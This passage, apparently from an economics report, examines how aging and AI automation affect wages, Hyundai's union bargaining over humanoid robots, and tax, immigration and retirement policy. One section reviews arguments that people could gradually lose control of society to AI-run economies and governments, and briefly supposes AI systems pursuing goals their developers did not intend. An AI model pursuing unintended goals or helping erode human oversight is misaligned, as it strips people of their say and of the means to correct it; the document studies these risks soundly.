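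The formula also holds ordinary capital fixed. If firms respond to AI by adding buildings and equipment until the return on them falls back to its old level, wages don't fall under this form of production, even when σ is above 3.03. Aging could support this investment by increasing savings. In Yango's simulations, longer lives lead people to save more, which gives each worker more capital and raises wages by about 0.14%. A shock of the same size to AI's productivity raises wages by only 0.03%.

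*How demography shapes the macroeconomic returns to automation* (Kuncz, Németh and Szabó-Bakos, 2026) models South Korea and four other countries. It assumes that robots are perfect substitutes for low-skilled workers but make high-skilled workers more productive. An additional robot therefore lowers low-skilled pay if nothing else changes. But the two groups' wages converge over the whole simulation, so a robot's immediate effect is a poor predictor of inequality decades later.

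The two models make different predictions about wages, but both predict that the labor share falls. It also fell in the aging countries that Acemoglu and Restrepo studied, and fell further in the industries best suited to robots. Neither model includes bargaining. In both, firms pay workers according to what one more worker adds to production, so a machine can't lower pay before it is installed. If Leduc and Liu are right about the threat of automation, both models leave out one way AI could hurt workers.

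### Pay in Japan

Japanese pay is now rising, as Goodhart and Pradhan would expect. Unions won an average increase of 5.01% in the 2026 spring wage negotiations, the third year in a row above 5%, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Unions Clinch 5.01 Pct Wage Hikes in 2026 Shunto* (2026). Unions with fewer than 300 members won 4.69%. Major companies agreed to an average increase of 5.37%, the largest in yen since comparable records began in 1976, according to Adnkronos' *Major Japanese Companies OK 5.37 Pct Pay Increase on Average* (2026).

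These figures make workers' gains look larger than they are. They include the regular raises employees get with seniority, which don't increase a company's average pay if well-paid older employees retire at the same time. The union figure comes from Rengo, a confederation that represents only about 10% of Japan's labor force, according to The Japan Times.

Adjusted for rising prices, wages grew 1.4% over the year to mid-2026, according to official figures summarized by the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT, 2026). People also worked 3.8% fewer hours, so real hourly pay rose faster, although one month's hours can depend on where weekends and holidays fall.

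The settlements suggest that Japanese workers can now get larger raises than they could a decade ago. A shortage of workers is a likely reason, but unions also ask for larger raises when prices are rising. The settlements don't show whether the labor share is recovering, because that depends on whether pay grows faster than the value of what workers produce.

### Hyundai's union and a robot that has not arrived

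A union in South Korea has already tried to bargain over robots before they reach the factory. In January 2026, Hyundai announced plans for Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics. According to Huxiu's *第一场“人类大战人形机器人”，发生在汽车工厂* (2026), Atlas will start sorting parts at Hyundai's plant in the US state of Georgia in 2028 and try assembling them around 2030. Hyundai has set no date for using Atlas in South Korea, but its union there demanded that no such robot enter a factory without the union's agreement. *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) reports that 92% voted in June to authorize a strike.

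The union also wanted fixed monthly pay for some workers whose earnings depend on their hours. Huxiu explains that members feared robots would reduce overtime before they replaced anyone. A count of jobs would not show this loss of overtime pay or the lower wage in the bargaining example.

Robots were only part of the dispute. Hyundai said the union's demands concerned pay and working conditions (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Hyundai заявила, что внедрение гуманоидных роботов не связано с бастующими рабочими*). Huxiu also describes pay, profit sharing and the retirement age as the main issues.

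The union went on strike for a total of 60 hours in July and August, including its first full-day strike in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) puts the lost production at about 55,200 vehicles. The two sides then reached a deal:

| | Hyundai's offer in July | Deal in August |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in monthly base pay | 89,000 won | 100,000 won |
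| Performance bonus, as a share of monthly pay | 350% | 400% |
| Additional payment | 10 million won | 12.7 million won |
| Company shares | 15 | 15 |

Hyundai also agreed to share information about new technology and hire 500 technical workers (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*). The reported terms do not give the union a veto over robots. Of the members who voted, 61.55% approved the deal (최, 2026, *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*).

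The union therefore gained more on pay than on control over technology. The promised jobs may not keep the workforce at its present size. The union has 39,638 members, and if their ages were spread evenly over a forty-year career, about 1,000 would retire each year. Hyundai will hire the 500 workers between the second half of 2027 and the end of 2028, and about 1,500 members would retire over that period at the same rate. Unless Hyundai also recruits others, its workforce could shrink without layoffs.

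The deal also raises the retirement age if the law changes. This would help members who want to keep working and slow the decline in union membership. It would also leave Hyundai with fewer vacancies for young people.

The union may have chosen a good time to bargain. Atlas can't yet build a car, so a strike still stops production, and Hyundai can't easily replace the union's members. If the robot can do assembly work by the early 2030s, the company will be able to keep more production going during a strike. A shortage of young Korean workers would then help the union less.

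## Would people keep their influence if AI could do most paid work?

Hyundai's workers won a better offer because the company could not build cars without them. Governments depend on workers too, and some researchers expect ordinary people to lose political influence if AI can do most paid work. No country has had an economy that could run without most of its people, so researchers have to rely on theory and historical comparisons.

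### How work gives people political influence

When workers strike, their employer loses output, and a general strike puts similar pressure on a government. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect unions to lose this leverage once employers can use AI instead of workers.

Workers also pay taxes. A government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to provide schools, roads and fair courts, because these raise people's earnings. Taxes on company profits provided only 11.5% of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, according to *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025). If AI did most of the work, governments would have to raise much more of their revenue from profits, and educating people would do less to increase that revenue.

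Finally, governments need police officers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. A government risks losing their loyalty if it mistreats the population it recruits them from. Who holds power may have long depended on who can fight. Drago and Laine cite work by MacInnes and colleagues (2024) on the Bronze Age, when bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron later let rulers arm much of the population, and power became less concentrated. Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance could reverse this change by letting a few people use force without persuading many others to fight.

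People could lose some kinds of influence before others. For example, strikes by insurance clerks might stop having any effect years before robots could replace the police.

### Wages without leverage

Pay and influence could also move in opposite directions. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, Acemoglu's co-author on the robot studies, models an economy that doesn't need human workers. The model assumes that markets are competitive, that AI can eventually do every kind of valuable work, including physical work through robots, and that computing power ("compute") grows without limit.

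Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while live performance and hospitality may be supplementary. AI eventually becomes able to do all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it. People may keep some supplementary work because automating it would use compute that is worth more elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports this as a prediction that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo presents it only as a possibility. If all work is bottleneck work, AI does some of every kind of work.

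In that case, a worker's wage is

W = A × C

where C is the amount of compute needed to do the worker's job and A is the value of what one unit of compute can produce. If an hour of someone's work would take 10 units of compute, and each unit can produce $3 of output, the wage is $30 an hour. The cost of the machine limits pay here, as it did in the bargaining example. For supplementary work that AI leaves to people, the wage is below this limit.

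Wages therefore stop rising with the size of the economy, while income from compute keeps growing. In this invented example, total wages stay at 100:

| Compute, as a multiple of what would replace all workers | Total wages | Total income | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 9 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 99 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

In the last row, a strike by every worker in the country would reduce output by 1%. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working today, but that "we would not be missed" in this future.

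Restrepo argues that workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AI. Some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive market they would earn at least as much outside the zone. The argument fails if land or energy is also scarce, because the zone would have to compete with AI companies for it. Restrepo expects this problem to be limited, since AI could help produce more energy and people own the land, though land ownership would not help people who rent. Workers in particular occupations can also lose income even if total wages rise, especially if AI suddenly becomes able to do the last task that made their skills scarce.

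The labor share might take a long time to fall. Restrepo puts the computing power of a human brain at between 10^15 and 10^18 operations per second, and the world's computers at about 10^21 in total. Even at the low estimate, a billion brains have a thousand times the computing power of those computers. This comparison is rough, because the figure for computers relies on a 2023 estimate and AI may need much less computation than a brain to do the same office work.

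### Two arguments that people would lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system trying to seize it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot function without human work and thought.
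3. If AI does the work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some existing incentives already reward harm to people, and AI may follow those incentives more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads between systems, for example when companies use their profits to influence laws.
6. If all the systems drift in this way, people may become unable to command resources or affect decisions, perhaps permanently.

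The third step depends on competition. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government may fear that requiring such approval would put it behind a rival. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome, in which people live well but have little say in decisions, and a severe one, in which they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

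Drago and Laine assume that governments and companies look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten those in power through elections or revolt. If AI replaced workers, they argue, the first reason would disappear. The governments and companies that control AI would get most of their income from it and have little incentive to pay for schools, wages or welfare. People without money or useful skills would find it hard to make demands, and AI surveillance could make revolt harder too. They call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of countries that grow rich on oil while their people stay poor.

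Their starting premise is too strong if they mean it as a complete account, because governments also spend money on people who will never repay it and pose no threat, such as those with severe dementia. Drago and Laine acknowledge that moral change and greater wealth have also led governments to care more about people, and AI could add to that wealth. But they expect incentives to matter more in the long run, because a country that ignores these incentives may lose to its rivals.

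Carvalho (2025), of the University of Oxford, also describes how AI could break democratic institutions, but considers this extreme outcome unlikely and thinks unprecedented human freedom is possible too.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes posted online in response to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people would still own capital after they stopped earning wages. If AI systems cannot own property, all the income from their work goes to people. If they can, governments could tax more than half of that income and give the money to people. Political leaders and the heads of AI companies would also have AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control, and they would be few enough to agree on a response. On this view, a small group gaining extreme power is much more likely than everyone losing it, unless AI systems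 pursue goals their developers did not intend.

Kulveit replied that ownership depends on a government willing to enforce property rights, so people would rely on the state even more than they do now. People can also keep formal power but lose actual control. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend them. Another commenter objected that British kings did not lose power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded and James II overthrown.

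This dispute makes little practical difference to a clerk or a carer, because both sides expect most people to lose influence if nothing changes. The notes describe how this could happen without anyone plotting to seize power, if owners and officials do nothing to restrain competition.

The notes also argue that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with AI's help. This is a good reason to doubt that the outcome is inevitable. But time helps only if people can still act, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that voting, protest and bargaining would become less effective during that period.

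*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. If millions of people lost their income, strikes or unrest might interrupt that progress before their influence was gone. Resistance would be most effective early on, while companies still needed many of the people resisting.

### Are AI profits like oil?

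Researchers have tested the comparison with oil more than any other part of the argument. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross found that countries that export a lot of oil tend to be more authoritarian. Ross suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low and spend generously, pay for security forces, and leave much of the population outside the modern industries where people often organize. These explanations resemble the ways work gives people influence.

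*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) disputed the finding that oil hinders democracy. Some lasting feature of a country, such as weak institutions, might make it both authoritarian and dependent on oil. So Haber and Menaldo compared countries with themselves over time, using data from 1800 to 2006, and found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy.

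Andersen and Ross reexamined the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They agree that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the years before the 1970s, but find a pronounced curse since about 1980. They argue that this is because foreign companies took much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when governments in developing countries gained control of it. So oil probably does hinder democracy, but only where the government receives the money.

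This condition makes oil a poor guide to what AI would do in most countries. Profits from developing AI go first to companies in the United States and China. Japan's government could lose wage-tax revenue without gaining much from those profits, which would leave it poorer but still dependent on its citizens. The American and Chinese governments would be in a position more like that of an oil state.

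Most of the research is also about whether authoritarian countries become democratic, not whether democracies fail. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil but those that were already highly democratic did not. Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and remains a strong democracy. The evidence from oil therefore gives more reason to worry about countries whose people already have little say.

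AI could still weaken people's influence more than oil wealth does. An oil-rich ruler needs people to run the ministries and the army, and knows that the oil will eventually run out. AI might do much of that work, and it does not run out. Studies of oil cannot show how a government would behave in those conditions.

### Threats of revolt and the right to vote

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine quote their comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 a year. Each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

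Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson give a similar explanation for democracy itself in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000). They argue that elites in 19th-century Europe gave more people the vote to prevent revolution. Promising the poor more money would not have been enough, because elites could break the promise once the unrest had passed. The vote made the promise credible by giving poorer people a lasting say over taxes and spending.

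If they are right, people gained the vote because elites feared revolt, and not simply because people were useful at work. The vote was meant to outlast that threat, so it might also outlast people's usefulness as workers. But if AI lets governments prevent any revolt, elites would have less reason to make new concessions or respect old ones. No one has been able to test either possibility. Drago and Laine stress the second, and conclude that to avoid the curse, a country probably needs to be a democracy before AI replaces its workers.

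### What aging adds

Retired people are good evidence that influence does not require a job. They can't strike, they pay little tax on wages, and armies don't recruit them, but politicians court them because they vote. Their voting power will also grow as populations age. The OECD projects that 46% of South Koreans aged 20 and over will be 65 or older in 2054, up from 23% in 2024.

However, retirees have this influence in societies where other people still work. Workers pay for many retirees' pensions, have parents who depend on them, and expect to grow old themselves. Younger people who never find work could not count on the same support, and in an economy run by AI nearly everyone would be in a retiree's position. Retirees' influence is therefore evidence that voting can protect people who don't work when a majority does, but not that it would protect a population in which almost no one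 works.

Older voters' interests could also conflict. Suppose a country's income is $100 billion, of which $60 billion is wages, and its public pensions cost $12 billion. A tax on wages would have to be 20% to pay for them. Now suppose AI doubles the country's income, wages stay the same, and pensions grow as fast as national income. The pensions would then cost $24 billion, which is 40% of wages but still 12% of national income. Retirees who live on public pensions would have a strong reason to support taxes on AI profits, while those who live on shares would have a reason to oppose them. Retirees with shares might otherwise gain from automation, through higher dividends and cheaper care.

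Aging could also reduce resistance to automation. Few people are likely to protest if companies automate jobs as workers retire, without laying anyone off. Similarly, a government with too few 20-year-olds to fill its army could buy autonomous weapons without dismissing any soldiers. People's loss of leverage could then look like a solution to a labor shortage, without the mass unemployment that would give early warning in a young country. This is reasoning rather than a research finding, and it leaves out the bargaining power that workers have while they are scarce.

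### Could people own the machines instead?

If most income goes to the owners of AI, one response is to make everyone an owner. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that governments could tax AI, give the money to everyone, and require people to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income without needing a new payment from the government each year. Restrepo mentions treating compute as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the income from it.

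Norway comes closest to this already. Its public fund invests the country's oil income and is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per Norwegian, according to Drago and Laine. A 3% return would give each person about $9,000 a year, which could supplement a salary but not replace it. Workers worldwide earn roughly $60 trillion a year, and replacing that at the same return would take funds worth $2,000 trillion, about eighteen times the world's annual output. Funds could grow toward that size only if AI made companies far more valuable than they are now. Shares in AI companies would be cheaper before that happened than after.

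A fund can hold shares in foreign companies, so a country without its own AI developers could still receive some of the profits from AI. This would especially suit aging countries, because they will have many pensions to pay and fewer wages to tax. It would not help countries that are too poor to save.

Owning the right assets is hard. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge (2025), who points out that English landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. In the online exchange about their paper, a commenter noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic at the time. People could avoid having to pick the winning companies by investing in a fund that owns a little of everything, but only if those companies sell shares to the public.

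Owning shares would also do more to replace people's income than their influence. A person with a few shares has almost no say in what a company does. A public fund can vote with millions of shares, but its managers answer to the government, so citizens can influence the fund only as much as they can influence the government. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the state gains leverage over people who come to depend on its payments. Individual accounts reduce this risk because a government would have to take money that people already own, instead of just stopping a payment. The risk would still be greater than today, because people who lose their savings now can usually go back to work.

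Neither kind of ownership restores the political influence people get from work. Shareholders cannot shut down a company by refusing to work, and a government that taxes dividends collects the same amount whether or not its citizens are educated. Owning shares also does not give soldiers a chance to refuse orders. People who lived on capital would therefore depend more on elections, courts and a free press. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil, which is partly why its fund has worked well. Countries that want to copy it would do better to set up their funds, and the rules that protect them, while employers and governments still need workers.

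## Can taxes, immigration and later retirement reduce the incentive to replace workers?

Governments can reduce the incentive to replace workers by changing taxes on labor and machines, or by making workers less scarce. Suppose a job costs a firm 100 before tax if a worker does it and 105 if a machine does. The worker is the better choice for the economy because the machine uses more resources. But with a 28% tax on labor and a 5% tax on machines, the worker costs 128 and the machine 110.25, so the firm buys the machine. The worker would be cheaper if the labor tax were below about 10% or the machine tax were above about 22%.

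Aging can strengthen this bias. Many countries fund pensions and health care partly by taxing wages, so a growing number of retirees tends to push up the tax on labor. If that tax rose from 28% to 33% in the example, the firm would be willing to pay up to 127 before tax for the machine, instead of 122. Firms in aging countries may therefore automate partly because of how governments fund pensions, even where workers are not scarce.

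### How the United States taxes workers and machines

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated effective US tax rates, which take deductions into account. They estimated the rate on labor at 25.5%, or 33.5% including the benefits people lose when they take a job. Their estimate for equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after a 2017 tax law.

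In a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the best tax rates are about 18% on labor and 27% on capital. Taxes do more harm when they lead people to work or save much less. Estimates suggest that the supplies of labor and capital respond about equally to taxes, which by itself would favor similar rates. But people who lose their jobs earn about 15% less in the long run, which the researchers take as a sign that employment would be too low even without taxes. They therefore recommend taxing labor less than capital.

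They also compared the tax cuts that Congress made between 2000 and the mid-2010s with other reforms that would have cost the government the same amount:

| Reform | Change in employment | Cost per additional job |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the capital tax from 20% to 10% (the actual reform) | 1.0% | $163,000 |
| Cut the capital tax to 8.6% and add an automation tax of 11.4% | 2.4% | $67,000 |
| Cut the labor tax from 25.5% to 21.1% | 3.6% | $46,000 |
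| Cut the labor tax to 18.2% and raise the capital tax to 26.7% | 5.1% | $32,000 |

The automation tax in the second reform applies only to tasks that people still do nearly as well as machines. With a 10% tax, a firm automates a task only if doing so saves more than 10%. The tax therefore prevents automation that would displace workers but hardly raise output, such as a machine that saves only 2%. In the model, adding such a tax to the tax system of the 2010s raises employment by 1.1% and lowers output by only 0.1%. The tax would be hard to collect, however, because the government would have to know how much each machine saves.

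Cutting the labor tax is effective partly because that tax applies to the whole wage, while a tax on capital applies only to the return. Suppose a $100,000 machine loses 14% of its value each year and investors want a 4% return after tax. The machine costs about $18,200 a year with a 5% tax on the return and $19,500 with a 27% tax, a difference of only 7%. The example at the start of this section treats both taxes as a percentage of the full cost, so it exaggerates how much a higher capital tax would discourage automation. Part of a labor tax cut would go to workers as higher take-home pay, which would not make them cheaper to employ but might lead more people to work.

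These results come from a model, and the best tax rates depend on its assumptions. A summary by Brookings, which published the paper, gives the best rates as 9% on labor and 22% on capital, probably from an earlier draft. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the gains are about half as large if market failures affect investment as seriously as employment. In both versions, the best tax rate is still lower on labor than on capital.

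The Tax Foundation, an American research group, objects that the argument overlooks the useful work cashiers can do once a shop installs self-checkout machines. In the model, displaced workers do move to other tasks, but this lowers pay, so fewer people want to work. ITIF (2020), a technology policy institute, argues that higher taxes on machinery would significantly reduce wage growth. The concern is reasonable for a general tax on equipment, which would make mechanics' diagnostic tools more expensive as well as robots.

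### The 2025 tax law

The United States has since cut taxes on machines again. The 2017 law let firms deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they bought it, but by 2025 the share they could deduct at once had fallen to 40%. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 permanently restored the full write-off.

A company that pays 21% tax and buys a $100,000 robot eventually saves $21,000 in tax, whenever it deducts the cost. If it spreads the deduction evenly over ten years, the savings are worth about $17,000 today at 5% interest. An immediate write-off is therefore like a 4% discount on the robot. (The real gain is smaller, because the ordinary American rules already let firms deduct more in the early years.)

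The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) gives the following rates for companies. They are not directly comparable with Acemoglu and colleagues' rates because the methods differ.

| Investment | Before the 2025 law | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Ready-made software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Skills specific to the firm | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |

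Firms could already deduct spending on their workers' skills at once, so the law removed an advantage that training had over software.

The law probably has a small effect on adoption. The Congressional Research Service estimates that it reduced the cost of using business assets by 2.3%, enough to raise investment by about 1.4%. The law may do more for invention, because the tax rate on research is now far below zero, which makes it a large subsidy. But a company gets the same subsidy whether it develops software to assist nurses or to replace them, so the law encourages invention without favoring either kind.

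### The case for taxing robots

Economists usually advise against taxing robots because firms use robots to make other things, so a tax would make production less efficient. They recommend that governments let firms produce as cheaply as they can and then redistribute the income. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, make an exception for people in routine jobs who can no longer move to other kinds of work. A robot tax protects these workers' pay by making the robots that could replace them more expensive.

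In an article for VoxEU, Guerreiro and colleagues put the best tax on robots at 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third, and zero once the workers who can no longer change occupations have retired. The tax ends then because young people can still choose other occupations, and a permanent tax would encourage them to train for jobs that machines do better.

Economists disagree about when to tax robots and how much. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, Costinot and Werning put the best tax at between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value, and find that it may shrink as automation spreads, even if inequality grows. According to *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026), the best policy in Thuemmel's model is nearly the reverse, with robots subsidized while they are new, then taxed as they become cheaper and inequality widens.

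*Inefficient Automation*, by Beraja and Zorzi, argues that governments should slow automation when they cannot fully support displaced workers. These workers can take a long time to find new jobs, and many cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. Firms ignore this hardship when they automate. The argument holds even if a government does not aim to reduce inequality.

An aging workforce strengthens the case for a temporary tax on robots in one respect, because it has more people who would find it hard to change occupation. But a robot that fills a vacancy displaces nobody, and a tax on care robots could leave a nursing home short of both carers and robots.

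The recommended rates would also change few decisions. A 7% tax would raise the cost of the machine in the earlier examples from $20 to $21.40 an hour. A firm that pays its workers $21 an hour would then keep them, but one that pays $24 would still automate.

A tax on profits would not change a firm's choice between automating and keeping its workers. Suppose a firm earns 100 if it automates and 95 if it keeps its workers. A 30% profit tax leaves it with 70 if it automates and 66.5 if it doesn't, so it still automates. A tax of 10 on the machines would instead reduce its earnings from automating to 90, so it would keep its workers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) proves that a profit tax leaves the choice unchanged if it takes the same share of all profits. Such a tax could still fund public ownership of capital or payments to displaced workers.

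A robot tax would also be hard to define. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). The International Federation of Robotics counts only machines that can be programmed to move along at least three axes, which excludes many automated machines and all office software. Firms could avoid a tax based on this definition by buying equipment that falls just outside it. They could also move production to a country without the tax, and the people who worked alongside the robots would lose their jobs.

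### South Korea's smaller tax credit

South Korea has tested something close to a robot tax. For years it had given firms a tax credit for buying automated equipment. The government that came to power in 2017 wanted large companies to pay more tax, and from 2018 it cut the credit from 5% to 3% for medium-sized firms and from 3% to 1% for large ones. Small firms kept their 7%. The press called this a robot tax, although firms still received a subsidy. For medium-sized and large firms, the change added $2,000 to the cost of a $100,000 robot.

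*Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025) found that automation investment fell sharply in industries with many affected firms. A later version of the study, in the dissertation *Essays on the real effects of Taxation* (2026), found that robot installations fell by 28% relative to the same industries in Japan.

The fall in robot purchases is surprisingly large for a 2% change in price, especially as only about a quarter of large firms used the credit. Some of it may have had other causes, since the government raised several other taxes at the same time and robot purchases in South Korea and Japan might have diverged anyway. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. In Japan, *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that firms eligible for a tax credit on equipment adopted more robots.

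The effect on jobs is less clear. The 2025 summary reports that affected firms hired more people, but in the later version the average effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Employment rose only at firms with enough money to invest freely. These firms also did better on measures based on sales and profits, which suggests that the larger credit had encouraged them to buy robots that were not worth the cost. Firms short of money just invested less. So discouraging automation does not always create jobs or reduce productivity.

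The dissertation also describes a study by Kang and colleagues, which found that employment rose by about 3.8% at firms with revenues between 50 and 200 billion won, while earnings per worker fell. The new employees may have earned less than existing staff, which would lower the average even if nobody's pay was cut. In Finland, by contrast, a subsidy for new technology led firms to make new products instead of replacing workers. These studies measure what firms bought and whom they employed, so they are evidence about how firms adopt technology, not about which technologies are invented.

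### Taxes on AI and computing

Most of the new proposals in 2026 concern AI. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists taxes on data centers, chips, data, AI companies and employers that automate. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes plans in Congress to tax the energy that data centers use and the tokens (small pieces of text) that language models process. According to Gordon and Patel's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Senator Ron Wyden has proposed limiting tax benefits for new data centers and adding an excise tax. Gordon and Patel complain that people are debating which tax to choose before settling what it should achieve.

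Many of the plans are mainly meant to raise money. A bill described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) would use a token tax to pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment. In Britain, a think tank has argued that changing demographics make tax reform essential, and *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump* (McElroy, 2026) presents a token tax as a possible source of revenue. If such a tax replaced part of the tax on wages, it could also make workers cheaper to employ.

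A token tax by itself would do little to protect office jobs. If software does an hour of office work for $1, a 50% tax raises the cost to $1.50. Matching an $18 hourly wage would take a 1,700% tax. The tax would apply both to a nurse's question about a drug and to an agent that handles insurance claims alone. The total tax on the agent would be higher because it uses many more tokens, but developers could respond by making agents use fewer tokens for the same work. That would change what developers invent without making it more helpful to workers.

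*Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes charging the tax at the point of sale, so a country could collect revenue from AI used there even if the developer is abroad. This would suit aging countries without large AI companies. The Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* warns that taxing computing power could slow innovation and make American companies less competitive.

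In an article for Brookings, Korinek and Lockwood recommend distinguishing AI services that people consume from AI that firms use as productive capital. A tax on a chatbot used at home is less likely to hold back production than a tax on the AI in a factory. But taxing home use has no effect on whether a firm replaces its workers, so the taxes that harm growth least may also do little to protect jobs.

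*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes that taxing AI becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, which could happen soon. Some of this switching might help an aging country, because it is short of carers. A tax that kept people in office jobs could make the shortage worse.

### How much immigration would be enough?

The number of immigrants a country would need depends on its goal. To keep the ratio of old to working-age people at its 2024 level, Germany would need 50% more people aged 20 to 64 in 2054 than the UN projects, and South Korea would need almost three times as many as projected. Immigrants grow old too, so a country that relied on them to keep the ratio steady would need more and more. In *Replacement Migration* (2000), the UN calculated that South Korea would need over 5 billion immigrants by 2050 to keep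 its ratio at the 1995 level.

Keeping the workforce from shrinking is more realistic but still demanding. For immigration to offset the decline the OECD expects in South Korea's workforce by 2064, more than a third of people aged 20 to 64 would have to be immigrants or their children.

Much smaller numbers of immigrants could still reduce the incentive to automate particular jobs, as the arrival of ethnic Germans did in West Germany. Immigration is the only policy in this section with direct evidence of an effect on invention, although that effect faded.

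The work immigrants do matters as much as their number. Immigrants who become carers relieve a shortage that software cannot. Immigrants with degrees could encourage automation in factories, which need graduates to install and operate the machinery. Where software costs far less than a clerk, no plausible number of immigrant clerks would lower wages enough to make people cheaper.

Immigration also moves workers between countries without adding to the world's supply. A nurse who leaves the Philippines for Japan eases Japan's shortage but may create one in the Philippines. If Japan buys far more care robots than the Philippines does, this migration would still give the companies that develop them less reason to replace nurses.

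### Can older workers fill the vacancies?

Later retirement would add only a modest number of workers. If there were equally many people of every age, raising the retirement age from 65 to 67 would expand the working-age population, now ages 20 to 64, by two years of age on top of 45, or 4.4%. If only half of the people affected kept working, the workforce would grow by about 2%. Aging countries have relatively many people in their sixties, so the real gain would be somewhat larger, but it would still replace only a small part of the workers South Korea expects to lose.

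Later retirement could even encourage automation in factories, if Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory is right. Older people who stay in support jobs increase the demand for production workers without adding to their supply, which would raise production wages and make robots more attractive. Acemoglu and Restrepo found a link between more older people and more robots, but it is only weak evidence that later retirement has this effect, because they counted everyone over 55, employed or not.

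Later retirement may delay automation because it leaves firms with fewer vacant jobs to automate. But a company that knows when its workers will leave can develop machines to replace them in the meantime.

Older workers would be more useful if jobs suited them better. *The Rise of Age-Friendly Jobs* (Acemoglu, Mühlbach and Scott, 2022) rated American occupations on features that older workers value, such as less physical effort and more flexible hours. Between 1990 and 2020, about three quarters of occupations became more age-friendly, and employment in those with above-average ratings grew by 49 million.

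Older workers did not get a disproportionate share of age-friendly jobs, because women and graduates of all ages like the same features. Men without a college degree gained least. An older factory worker may therefore have to compete with a young graduate for a suitable job, and creating such jobs does not by itself guarantee that older people will fill gaps in the workforce.

Many of the least physical jobs are also in offices, while the worst shortages are in care. A 62-year-old carer may be good at noticing that a patient is unwell but unable to lift the patient. Lifting equipment could make the job possible, and it would assist the carer instead of replacing her. Subsidizing such equipment would probably fill more care jobs than raising the retirement age alone, because some older workers would still be unable to lift patients without it.

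### Can one country change what developers build?

A government can more easily change what domestic firms buy than what developers build for the world. South Korea buys roughly 5% of the world's new robots. If a tax reduced its purchases by 28%, world demand would fall by only 1.4%, and robot makers would have little reason to change their research. China buys more than half of the world's new robots, so its subsidies have much more influence on what robot makers develop.

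A large country could somewhat weaken the incentive to automate by lowering labor costs. The cut in the American labor tax from 25.5% to 21.1% would lower employers' labor costs by almost 6% if take-home pay stayed the same. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the average cost of labor across the world market would fall by about 1.4%. If developers responded as strongly as the machinery makers Hémous and colleagues studied, they would file 3% to 7% fewer automation patents. The same tax cut in South Korea would reduce automation patents by at most about half a percent. Like the earlier estimates for aging, both figures are probably too high for AI.

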